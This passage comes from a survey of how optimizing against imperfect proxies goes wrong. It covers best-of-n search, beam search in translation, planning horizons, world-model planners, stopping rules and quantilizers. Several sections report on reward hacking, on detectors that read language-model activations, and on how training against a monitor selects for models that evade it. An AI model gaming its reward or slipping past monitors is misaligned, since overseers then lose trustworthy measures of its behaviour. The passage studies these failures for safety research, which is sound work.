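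Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula for one task. Let a be the chance that a candidate is correct and passes, and s the chance that it passes at all. If the system picks at random among the passing candidates and fails when there are none, its success rate with n candidates is

(a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)^n).

For example, suppose a model writes a correct program 10% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. The success rate rises from 10% with one candidate to 55% with ten, and levels off at 69%.

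This curve never falls. The declines that Stroebl and colleagues report appear when they penalize wrong programs that pass. With a penalty four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation. At higher penalties, it was sometimes zero.

A small number of attempts can be best because tasks vary in difficulty. On a single task, each new attempt has the same odds as the last, so the expected payoff either keeps rising towards its limit or is negative from the start. But across many tasks, the easy ones pass early, and later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a pass is more likely to be false. Suppose a model solves half the tasks 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, with the same 5% false pass rate and the same penalty of four for a false pass. The average payoff is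 highest at two attempts and negative by five. For some models, though, Stroebl and colleagues found that false passes increased only gradually and the best number of attempts was much higher, a difference they could not explain.

When a system picks the answer that a verifier scores highest, its accuracy depends on how often the very highest-scoring answers are correct. Adding more verifiers helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 questions were marked correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

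A verifier that never passes a wrong answer has no such cap. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of proof checkers, which confirm each step of a formal proof.

### Where no decline appeared

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy doesn't always lead to a decline. Declines were rare in the broadest test so far, *Whether or Where?*, which examined 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 answers per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all on a programming task. Only one combination met the paper's strict standard for a rise and fall, with accuracy peaking at two candidates and dropping 6 percentage points by 32. Three others got worse from the start, by 8 to 17 points, which is arguably more worrying because any search at all did harm.

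In text-to-image generation, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) found that accuracy across 398 prompts was still rising at 32 candidates. Accuracy on hard prompts rose until about 120 candidates and then levelled off. In one category of prompt, accuracy peaked at 20 candidates and was 0.6 points lower at 32.

These results are reassuring only for searches of the sizes tested. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores can change the average accuracy of best-of-32 by at most about 3 percentage points, but with 1,000 candidates it would affect most choices. *Whether or Where?* proves that no finite pool of answers can rule out a decline at larger n. A later section covers how to use such data to choose n.

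### What a synthetic gold reward cannot show

The gold model is a learned approximation of human judgement. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. One of their examples illustrates the second gap. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 selected "A sponge". Best-of-30,000 selected a description of a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge.

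The gold model and the proxy may also share errors. If both overrate long or confident answers, a search that exploits this raises both scores, so the measured declines may understate the real ones. Gao and colleagues built both from the same family of models and acknowledge that correlation between them could limit how well the results transfer. Aouad and colleagues used different families, which should help, though similar training data could still produce similar mistakes.

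Average gold scores are also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. In the grid example, the average true value rose until about 30 candidates, even though the risk of a dangerous plan grew with each added candidate. If the gold model didn't penalize the flaw, its scores would show no loss. Experiments that check answers directly don't need a gold model, but they cover only tasks with checkable answers, and they also report averages.

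Gao and colleagues caution that their scaling laws may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a proxy, so a KL budget fitted to weaker models may be too large for stronger ones.

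## When do searching less and planning less far ahead give better decisions?

Best-of-n compares finished options, but many optimizers build an option step by step, as when a system translates a sentence word by word or a robot plans a series of movements. Such a search has a width, the number of options it keeps or compares, and a depth, the number of steps it looks ahead. Limiting either saves computation and can also improve decisions when the model is inaccurate.

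### Wide searches in machine translation

A neural translation system gives each possible next word a probability, and the probability of a whole translation is the product of its words' probabilities. Beam search extends several partial translations one word at a time and keeps only the most probable ones, and the number it keeps is called the beam size.

In older statistical translation systems, larger beams usually improved quality, with diminishing returns. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that in neural systems, quality peaked and then fell as beam size increased in almost all of the eight language pairs they tested. The best beam size ranged from 4 for Czech–English to around 30 for English–Romanian. Quality fell mainly because larger beams produced shorter translations. Dividing each translation's score by its length moved the best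 beam size to between 30 and 50 in most cases, but quality still dropped beyond that.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable German translation of every sentence in a test set of 2,169 English sentences. The search was feasible because each added word lowers a translation's probability, so a program can abandon a partial translation once it is less probable than the best complete one found so far. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

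| Search | BLEU | Sentences where the search missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word at a time, no alternatives kept | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation under the model contained no words at all.

Weak search had hidden this error because beam search compares translations before they are complete. Suppose each word of a good 40-word translation has a probability of 80%. The whole translation then has a probability of about 1 in 7,500. If the model gives a 1 in 5,000 chance to stopping before the first word, the empty translation scores higher. But at the first step, beam search compares stopping with the likely first words, and a beam of 10 discards it long before the good translation's probability falls below 1 in 5,000. This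 fits Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that the empty translation scored highest for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). Even a beam of 100 missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of the sentences.

Better models also preferred empty translations, but less often. The strongest system Stahlberg and Byrne tested still did so for 25.8% of sentences. When they banned translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence, exact search mostly chose ones just above the limit. When they fixed the length to that of the beam search translation, exact search scored 37.0 on a subset of the sentences, the same as a beam of 10. So almost all the harm came from the model's bias toward short translations, and searching harder was safe once that bias could no longer affect the length.

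In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found a similar flaw with a different cause. Some "translations" in the training data repeat the source sentence. The first word of a copy is improbable, but the rest is very probable once that word is in place, so only a wide beam keeps the copy. In English–French translation, the share of copies rose from 2.6% with a beam of 1 to 3.5% with a beam of 20.

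A narrow beam protects against both flaws because each starts with an improbable step, but it would not protect against a flaw that starts with ordinary words. It also lacks the guarantee of best-of-n, which multiplies the risk by at most n. Beam search always returns the same translation for a given sentence, so even a beam of 1 can raise a translation's probability from 1 in 7,500 to 1, a density ratio of 7,500.

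### How far ahead to plan

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that planning less far ahead can give better decisions when the model is learned from limited data. They studied planners that discount future rewards, counting a reward t steps away at γ^t of its value, where γ is below 1. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ is 0.99.

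Let H be the horizon that the designers care about and h the shorter one used for planning. The planner estimates how actions change the state of the world from n samples of each action in each state, and then follows the best policy for the estimated model. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss compared with the truly best policy is at most

R·[(H − h) + 2h²·√(ln(2SAΠ/δ) / (2n))],

where R is the largest possible reward per step, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and Π is the number of policies that could be optimal at horizon h.

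The first term is the bias from planning too few steps ahead and so ignoring later rewards. It shrinks to zero as h approaches H. The second term is the variance, the loss from random errors in the estimated model, and it grows with h. For a single policy, a standard inequality limits the error in each estimated value, and this limit shrinks like 1/√n. But the planner picks from Π policies, so the limit has to hold for all of them at once, which adds ln Π. One factor of h appears because long-run values are larger, and the other because errors accumulate over the steps.

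A shorter horizon also reduces Π. A planner that considers only the next reward has one best policy, whatever the model predicts about later states. At long horizons, almost any policy could be the best for some set of transition probabilities. Planning further ahead therefore means searching over more policies, which makes the model's errors more likely to affect which one the planner chooses.

If we treat the logarithm as a constant L, the bound is lowest at h = √(n/(8L)), so doubling this horizon takes four times as much data. However, the bound is too loose to use for choosing a horizon, because its minimum is R·(H − h/2), while the worst possible loss is R·H.

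Experiments support planning less far ahead when data is limited. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and evaluated decisions using a discount factor γ of 0.99. With 5 to 50 short sequences of data, the best γ for planning averaged less than about 0.65, which corresponds to looking roughly three steps ahead instead of 100. The best γ rose as the data grew. Similarly, when a planner had a perfect simulator but could sample only a limited number of futures, an intermediate depth worked best, and the best depth increased as the number of samples went from 5,000 to 100,000.

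Jiang and colleagues chose the horizon by cross-validation. They planned with a model built from part of the data and evaluated the resulting policy in a model built from the rest. This performed nearly as well as the best fixed horizon at each amount of data, but it can detect only errors that differ between the two parts. If a grid simulator omits cascading failures, they will be missing from both parts. A short horizon can also miss delayed harm, since a planner that looks one hour ahead may choose a plan that overloads a line in three hours.

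### Short simulations from real states

An agent can rely less on its model and still pursue distant goals by running many short simulations. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that records real experience, trains a model on it, and then simulates k steps starting from the recorded states. A separate learned estimate of long-run value covers what happens after those k steps, so the agent can pursue distant rewards without simulating the whole path to them.

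Janner and colleagues' first theoretical bound implied that the best simulation length k was zero, which would mean not using the model at all. The bound used a worst-case estimate of how quickly the model's errors grow as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. They then measured this growth and found it was slower for models trained on more data. A bound that uses the measured error allows short simulations if the error is low enough.

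On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule lengthened the simulations from 1 step to 15 during training. Keeping them at one step throughout preserved much of the benefit. Simulations of 200 steps were still fairly accurate but trained the policy less well, and 500-step simulations were too inaccurate to be useful. The model's predicted returns closely followed the real ones, and across tasks they tended to be too low, whereas exploitation would have made them too high. This may be partly because the method uses several models at once, which makes any single model's mistakes harder to exploit.

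A single limit on k is the same in states where the model is accurate and states where it isn't. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (Xiao and colleagues, 2019) instead sets the horizon for each state from a learned estimate of the model's error there. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) applies a similar idea to Janner and colleagues' method. Both approaches depend on learned error estimates, which can also be wrong.

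Planners that choose actions directly from a model also have a best planning horizon. *HaM-World* (2026) varied only the horizon, not the model, on four control tasks. The best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the standard six steps.

Failures on distant goals can also come from a bad way of scoring plans, which a shorter horizon would not fix. In a navigation task with two rooms, *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) found that planning with the most accurate one-step model reached distant goals only 26% of the time, while planning with the least accurate of three models reached them 80% of the time. The planner scored each plan only by where it ended. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) replaced this score with a learned one based on the time needed to reach the goal, and success with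 the most accurate model rose to 98% for both near and distant goals. With a less accurate model, success under the new score was only 34%.

### Search budgets in learned world models

The clearest recent measurements of exploitation come from robot planners that use learned world models. These models predict what a camera will see after a sequence of actions. The planner looks for actions whose predicted result is closest to an image of the goal. It usually uses the cross-entropy method, which samples a few hundred action sequences, keeps the best-scoring ones, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats.

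Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, executed the current plan in a simulator after every round of the search. On the Wall task, where an agent has to go through a door, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It fell to 39% after the standard 30 rounds and to 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The planner solved 122 problems at some point in the search, but its final plans failed on 64 of them. In seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner that Tian and colleagues tested, the final plans failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that earlier plans had solved. In the other six, they failed on at most 8%.

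They also found that on Wall, 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to the true cost at round 10, but only 44% did at round 20. By then the search was selecting mostly for model error. Tripling the candidates per round produced no significant change, whereas doubling the rounds cut success sharply. Each round builds on the errors that earlier rounds selected, so two searches that score the same number of candidates can exploit a model to different degrees.

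Tian and colleagues found that stopping the search early helped, but less than adding a "round-trip check". They chose the stopping round on separate problems. The check uses a small network to infer the actions from the predicted states, and penalizes plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones.

| Task | Full search | Stopped early | Full search with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 39% | 56% | 76% |
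| Cube (moving a block) | 64% | 68% | 79% |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 77% | 77% | 81% |

The errors on Wall came from the training data, in which the recorded positions changed by only half the distance the agent moved in the images. The model's validation error looked normal. Training the model further on corrected positions raised the success rate with the full search to 82%.

More search is the right remedy when a planner fails because it has not found a good plan, rather than because the model scored the plans wrongly. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by giving the model a plan known to work. If the model scores this plan above everything the search tried, the search was too weak, and if it scores a failed plan at least as high, the scoring is at fault. Search caused 29 of 34 failures on PushT, where a robot pushes a block into position, while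 scoring caused all 67 failures on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks.

A search four times as large then solved 70 of 96 PushT episodes, up from 62. On Metaworld it solved 43 of 112 tasks, down from 45, even though it found plans with better predicted results on 108 of the 112. With a second world model, the larger search solved slightly more tasks in both settings, but the gain on Metaworld could be due to chance. When Jia and colleagues made the PushT model less precise without changing the task, most failures became scoring failures. The right amount of search therefore depends on the model as well as the task.

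A limit on search can easily be too tight. On a PushT benchmark, *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that a wider search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4%. *IMWM* (2026) found that a planner with a limited search still failed on some tasks even when it used the real simulator instead of a learned model.

### Choosing the cap from data

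The model's scores are a poor guide for when to stop searching. On Wall, among problems that the search had already solved, the predicted cost was no better than chance at telling failed plans from successful ones. Choosing a cap therefore requires checking some true outcomes. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a planner with full and reduced budgets on the same tasks and accepted the smaller budget if performance stayed within a set tolerance. They found that the budget needed varied by model and task.

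For best-of-n, Khalaf and colleagues offer a more mathematical approach. Their theorem implies that as n grows, the average true reward follows one of four patterns:

- It keeps improving.
- It rises and then falls, which they call reward hacking.
- It falls and then rises, which they call reward grokking.
- It declines from the start.

This doesn't hold for every relationship between the proxy and the true reward, as an earlier counterexample showed. The proof uses a result about how averages of a fixed function can change sign, but applies it to a function that changes with n. A version with an added condition does hold for best-of-n. If the true reward has a single peak as one moves up the proxy ranking, the average true reward has at most one peak as n grows.

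Khalaf and colleagues infer how true reward changes with the number of candidates, n, from its slope at the bottom and top of the proxy ranking. The slope at the top determines how true reward changes when n is very large. But the slope at the bottom doesn't reliably predict the effect of a small search, because a randomly drawn candidate can fall anywhere in the ranking. The average gain in true reward from a second candidate is exactly twice the covariance between true reward and proxy rank, with ranks scaled from 0 to 1.

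Soft best-of-n is a gentler alternative to best-of-n. It draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). The inverse temperature λ controls how strongly the method favors high scores, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-n. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no option's density ratio can exceed the smaller of n and e^λ. Setting λ to 3 therefore keeps the ratio below about 20, however many candidates the system draws.

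Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates, one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ, and keeps the one with the highest score. When scores are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum needed for the same average score. Its largest density ratio is μ + 1, the same as for best-of-n when n = μ + 1.

HedgeTune, Khalaf and colleagues' tuning algorithm, uses a set of answers with known true rewards. It converts proxy scores to ranks u between 0 and 1 and, for best-of-n, finds the n that solves

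∫ r(u)·(1 + n·ln u)·u^(n−1) du = 0,

where r(u) is the true reward at rank u. The factor 1 + n·ln u is negative for ranks below e^(−1/n) and positive above it. A slightly larger search moves probability from the lower ranks to the higher ones, and at the solution the true reward gained equals the true reward lost. In one toy example, the average true reward rises from 0.19 with one candidate to 0.68 with 12, and falls to 0.32 with 80. HedgeTune found the peak.

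Khalaf and colleagues also ran two experiments with language models. In the first, a model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The researchers made the proxy match the true reward except among the top-scoring summaries, where they reversed it. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, with around 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

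The second experiment used a gold reward model and 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. As n grew, the gold score rose and then fell with some proxies, fell from the start with others, and recovered late with a few. Where there was a peak, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached it and then stayed nearly level as n grew further. Khalaf and colleagues chose these settings using the gold scores, so the results show what a well-tuned cap can achieve, but not how well a small audit would find it.

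### Where calibration fails

Most of the information about the best n comes from a small share of the answers. At n = 100, the boundary rank e^(−1/n) is about 0.99, so the upper side of HedgeTune's equation depends on the top 1% of answers. A random sample of 1,000 labelled answers contains only about ten of these. Labelling more of the high-scoring answers would help, as long as the calculation corrects for how often each rank occurs. Plotting the whole estimated curve is also safer than accepting the first solution, which could be a low point or one of several peaks.

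Rare disasters are harder to handle. If the grid operators label 1,000 random plans, there is a 90% chance that none of them has the one-in-10,000 flaw. The data would then show only the benefits of search, so the operators would choose the largest n available. If the sample contained one flawed plan, the estimated rate would be ten times too high, and the operators would search about 4 plans instead of the optimal 28.

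For this kind of harm, operators can base the cap on the risk they accept instead of average outcomes. If they accept a 0.1% risk and the source produces at most one flawed plan in 10,000, they can search up to ten plans, no matter how the simulator scores them.

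## When should training against an imperfect objective stop?

Training raises a policy's proxy score in many small steps, so a run that ends badly can pass through good policies on the way. Early on, many changes raise both the proxy and the true value, such as dropping actions that are bad under both. Once the policy has made all of these changes, the proxy can rise only through others, some of which may lower the true value. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this process geometrically and derives a rule for when to stop.

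### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Their theory covers tasks with a finite number of states and actions. A policy's occupancy measure η lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with steps further in the future counting for less:

η(s, a) = Σ γ^t × P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t),

where the sum runs over all steps t. The policy's expected total reward is the sum of η(s, a) × R(s, a) over all states and actions. If we treat η as the coordinates of a point, a reward function becomes a direction, and a policy earns more reward the further it lies in that direction.

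The points that policies can reach form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, because the limits on η are linear. For example, no frequency can be negative. The corners correspond to policies that always take the same action in a given state. With S states and A actions, the polytope has S × (A − 1) dimensions.

The angle between the proxy and the true reward measures the mismatch between them, ignoring any part of either reward that is the same for every policy. At 0 degrees, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

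Inside the polytope, the fastest way to raise the proxy reward is to move straight in its direction. This also raises the true reward if the angle between the two reward directions is below 90 degrees. When the path reaches a side of the polytope, it has to turn and follow that side, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose a grid controller makes one choice each day and one each night, and days and nights count equally. Two states with two actions each give a two-dimensional polytope, here a square with sides of length 1. The horizontal position is the share of days on which the controller charges a battery from cheap solar power, and the vertical position is the share of nights on which it runs the power lines close to their limits. Training starts at the centre, where the controller chooses at random.

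The proxy is the money saved. Both choices save money but the battery saves more, so the proxy points right, 20 degrees above the horizontal. The true reward also counts the risk of blackouts and points 15 degrees below the horizontal, 35 degrees from the proxy.

Training moves in the proxy's direction until it hits the right side of the square, at a height of 0.68. If both rewards have length 1, the proxy has risen by 0.53 and the true reward by 0.44. The controller now charges the battery every day, so it can save more money only by running the lines near their limits more often. The path turns and climbs to the top right corner, which raises the proxy by another 0.11 but lowers the true reward by 0.08.

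A turn doesn't always cause a decline. If the true reward had pointed slightly upwards, it would have kept rising along the side.

### The stopping rule

Operators don't know the true reward, but they may be willing to assume that its angle to the proxy is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues proved that a step from one policy to another would lower at least one reward within that angle exactly when

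(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy).

To see why, let φ be the angle between the step and the proxy. The left side divided by the proxy's length is cos φ. A step lowers a reward if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, and the largest possible angle for a reward within θ of the proxy is φ + θ. A fall is therefore possible when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ < sin θ. (The theorem as printed allows θ up to 180 degrees, but this argument works only up to 90.)

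The rule stops training just before the first step that meets this condition. The paper's pseudocode has the inequality backwards, so anyone implementing the rule should work from the theorem.

In the drawing, the proxy gains 1 per unit of distance on the first stretch and sin 20°, or 0.34, along the side. With an assumed angle of 35 degrees, the threshold is 0.57, so training stops on reaching the side, where the true reward peaks. With an assumed angle of 15 degrees, the threshold is 0.26, so training continues to the corner. This would be safe if the assumption were correct, because every reward within 15 degrees of the proxy increases at least slightly along the side. But the actual angle is 35 degrees, so the true reward falls all the way to the corner.

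The rule is optimal for a cautious operator because it trains for as long as possible without taking a step that could lower any reward within the angle. On a path that always raises the proxy as fast as possible, the gain per unit of distance never increases, so once one step could lower such a reward, every later step could too.

Karwowski and colleagues also state that the stopping point has the highest worst-case true reward of any policy in the run. This is true in the drawing if we measure gains from the starting policy. It can fail in three or more dimensions, where a path can curl back towards the line it started on, and training past the stopping point can then improve the worst case.

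This caution can sacrifice a large gain in true reward. For example, the true reward could point 50 degrees above the horizontal and still be within 35 degrees of the proxy. Stopping at the side would then give up about a third of the gain available from continuing to the corner.

### How often true reward fell, and what stopping cost

Karwowski and colleagues tested 30,400 combinations of rewards and small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and random networks of states. They drew a true reward at random and created proxies at various angles to it. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. This figure depends on how they sampled the rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often real systems would overoptimize.

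Larger angles led to larger and earlier declines. Agents that gave less weight to the future had slightly smaller declines, which fits the evidence that planning less far ahead can limit exploitation of a model.

The stopping rule prevented every decline when it used the actual angle. On average, it lost between 10% of the true reward in random networks and 44% in grids with a cliff. The loss varied widely and was close to zero in half of the random networks. For runs with a decline, a line fitted to the results implies that stopping was better than continuing, on average, only when the decline exceeded about a fifth of the range between the worst and best policies.

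Operators could also use the rule to decide when to pause and learn more about the true reward. A better estimate would reduce the angle and allow training to continue. Karwowski and colleagues sketch this procedure and argue that it reaches the best policy if the estimates converge on the true reward.

The method is hard to apply to large systems. The number of corners grows exponentially with the number of states, so Karwowski and colleagues used an approximation even in their small worlds. For a language model, the states would include every possible partial text.

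### Stopping signals in practice

The most direct way to decide when to stop is to measure true value again during training. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, describe collecting new human ratings at intervals and stopping when they decline. This is simple but expensive. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, tested an automatic version that stops a run after an evaluation score falls twice in a row and keeps the best saved model. They compared it with other rules on simulated training runs, including some that overoptimized and some that kept improving.

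| Stopping rule | Overoptimizing runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two consecutive falls in evaluation score | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| A fixed point, 50% or 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |

The simulated evaluation scores were designed to fall whenever a run overoptimized. The results therefore show that the rule works with noisy scores, but real evaluations can also miss overoptimization entirely. Frequent evaluation is also important, since evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

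Average ratings can also hide rare, dangerous behaviour, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends adversarial prompts and safety tests as well as held-out human judgements.

A KL budget requires no evaluation during the run, but developers have to choose it beforehand. They usually base it on earlier runs in which they measured true value, and adjust it for any change in the amount of preference data. A budget chosen for one model or training algorithm may not suit another, and it still permits small, targeted changes that do a lot of harm. In a discussion of their paper, Gao and colleagues explained that they used KL divergence mostly because earlier work had.

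When an agent trains inside a learned simulation, developers can check whether several models predict that it is improving. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, trained several neural networks on the same real data to predict how a simulated robot would move. The networks differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. After every five updates to the policy, the method checked how many networks predicted an improvement, and training continued while more than 70% did. If the policy kept failing this check for 25 updates, the agent collected new real data and retrained the networks.

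With a single network, the predicted performance of a swimming robot rose while its real performance fell. Agreement among several networks worked well as a stopping signal across the tasks. Stopping after a fixed number of updates also worked well, but only if the number was right for the task. Kurutach and colleagues found that stopping according to the robot's real performance was too cautious, since it left little room for exploration and so produced worse data for the next round of training.

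Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake, such as leaving out cascading failures. New data can correct this, but only after the controller has tried a plan that causes such a failure. The ensembles of reward models that Coste and colleagues tested can share errors in the same way.

If the reward has several components, each may stop being useful at a different point. Moskovitz and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write replies in everyday conversations. One component measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent. They used other automatic measures of text quality as the true value of a reply. Training on either component alone made the true value rise and then fall. The best thresholds for training on both components differed from the best thresholds for each alone, because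 the components were correlated.

Moskovitz and colleagues' best method adjusted the weights of the components during training to hold each one at its threshold, while keeping the model close to its starting point. It remained more stable than ordinary training when they trained both for three times as long. Setting the thresholds 10% too low limited the gains, and setting them 10% too high led to overoptimization. Finding the thresholds requires some measurements of true value, and they tested the method with only two components. A policy's behaviour can also get worse while its score stays the same.

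Other signals come from inside the models. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extend *InfoRM* (2024), a method that trains a reward model to keep only the information that predicts people's preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that answers GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking lay far, in the reward model's internal representation, from the answers the language model gave before reinforcement learning. They measure the share of answers that are unusually distant and propose stopping when it rises.

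This signal depends on a special type of reward model, because ordinary ones didn't show the same pattern. It could also miss any hacking that looks normal to GPT-4. With the suggested cutoff, about 1% of normal answers would count as unusual by chance, which would hide a flaw that affects one answer in 10,000.

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao instead look at activations, the numbers a language model computes internally as it writes. They trained a detector on two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking and one on ordinary instructions, then tested it on models trained on a mixture of both kinds of data. Compared with GPT-4o's judgements, the detector scored between 0.76 and 0.95 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It needs known examples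 of hacking, and this experiment didn't test it during reinforcement learning. Without using such examples, *Breaking Bad* (2026) identifies an internal state that precedes reward hacking, which might help to detect unfamiliar hacks.

Detectors can become less reliable if developers use them in training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found that a detector's initial accuracy poorly predicts how well it works once a model trains against it. Using a detector only to stop training should reduce this problem, because the model receives no reward for avoiding detection. But if developers keep restarting training until the detector flags nothing, they are still selecting for models that evade it.

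### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers cannot know in advance when further optimization will become harmful. As with the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier, the effect of strong optimization depends on how often extreme gaps between the proxy and the true goal occur. The paper argues that developers cannot know how often, because no one can express the true goal mathematically. It recommends stopping early enough to leave a safety margin, or limiting what the model can represent.

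This argument seems too strong in general. People can judge individual outcomes without a formula for what they want, and developers can use those judgements to estimate the gap. For example, Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula held up in much larger searches, but they could measure the gold reward, and the errors were common enough to show up in averages. The argument is much more convincing for errors that are very rare or that evaluators can't recognize. Maier and colleagues also consider harmful optimization a plausible default for general-purpose AI, but this is a judgement, since the theorems cover only particular families of distributions.

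The angle-based rule still faces the difficulty, because it requires a bound on the angle. Suppose a grid planner starts with 10,000 equally likely plans. The simulator scores 9,999 of them exactly right, and their true values follow a standard normal distribution. The remaining plan is dangerous, with a true value of −100, but the simulator scores it 5, higher than any other plan. The actual angle between the scores and the true values is about 48 degrees. As training raises the average score as fast as possible, the average true value peaks at 1.43 and then falls to −100. The table shows where the rule would stop.

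| Assumed angle | Chance of the dangerous plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.02% | 0.24 |
| 48° (correct) | 0.05% | 0.70 |
| 20° | 0.18% | 1.25 |
| 5° | 1.6% | 0.75 |
| 0° | 100% | −100 |

Assuming an angle of 90 degrees means assuming only that the proxy doesn't point against the true reward, and even this allows some improvement. Using the correct angle is safe but gives up half of the possible gain. If the operators estimated the angle from 1,000 random plans, they would probably miss the dangerous plan and get 0 degrees, so the rule would never stop training.

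Adding a safety margin by assuming 5 degrees instead of 0 avoids almost all of the loss here. But the operators couldn't learn from their sample that 5 degrees was enough. If the dangerous plan had a true value of −1,000, the sample would look identical, but the average true value with this margin would be about −14.

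## What does choosing at random among the best options guarantee?

To use the angle-based stopping rule safely, the grid operators would have to know how wrong the simulator's scores can be. The quantilizer, a rule Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015, instead requires knowing how often the trusted source does harm, which the operators are more likely to know. It picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by proxy score.

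Quantilization refines satisficing, in which an agent accepts any option that passes a threshold. Taylor et al. (2016) explain why a threshold alone is not enough. Suppose a capable system has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty. The first plan it considers might be to make as many as physically possible, which would pass the threshold. A satisficer might also build a second system that maximizes. A quantilizer can choose such plans too, but only if the base distribution contains them, and with at most 1/q times their probability under that distribution.

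### The guarantee and its proof

Let D(a) be the probability of option a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Options in the top fraction have Q(a) = D(a)/q, and the rest have zero. (An option that straddles the cutoff gets whatever probability is left over.) Let c(a) be a hidden cost, which the proxy ignores and which is never negative. Then:

1. Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every option.
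2. Q(a) × c(a) ≤ D(a) × c(a)/q, because c(a) is not negative.
3. Adding over all options, the expected cost under Q is at most 1/q times the expected cost under D.

With q = 0.1, the grid planner picks at random from the top tenth of the trusted source's plans, and the risk of a dangerous plan can rise from 1 in 10,000 to at most 1 in 1,000. It reaches this limit if the simulator ranks every dangerous plan in the top tenth. With q = 0.01, the limit is 1 in 100. These figures are for a single decision, and a later section covers repeated ones.

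For best-of-n the factor is n, so best-of-10 and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 have the same worst case.

Operators can easily build a close approximation of a quantilizer for a single choice if they can sample from the base distribution, although LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. They draw N plans, keep the k with the highest scores, and run one of those at random. The expected total harm of the N plans is N times that of one draw. The k remaining plans account for no more than that total, and each has a 1/k chance of running, so the expected harm is at most N/k times that of the base distribution.

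The table compares three rules with a factor of 10, using the bell-curve scores and errors from earlier and leaving out the flaw.

| Rule | Plans scored | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 1.09 |
| Random pick from the top 10 of 100 | 100 | 1.22 |
| Exact quantilizer, q = 0.1 | No limit | 1.24 |

Scoring more plans improves the result here without weakening the guarantee, as long as the share that survives stays the same.

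### Why no other rule has a better guarantee

Taylor proved that if the operators know only that the hidden cost averages at most k under the base distribution, no other rule earns a higher average proxy score for the same guarantee. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates the theorem and proves it in two main steps.

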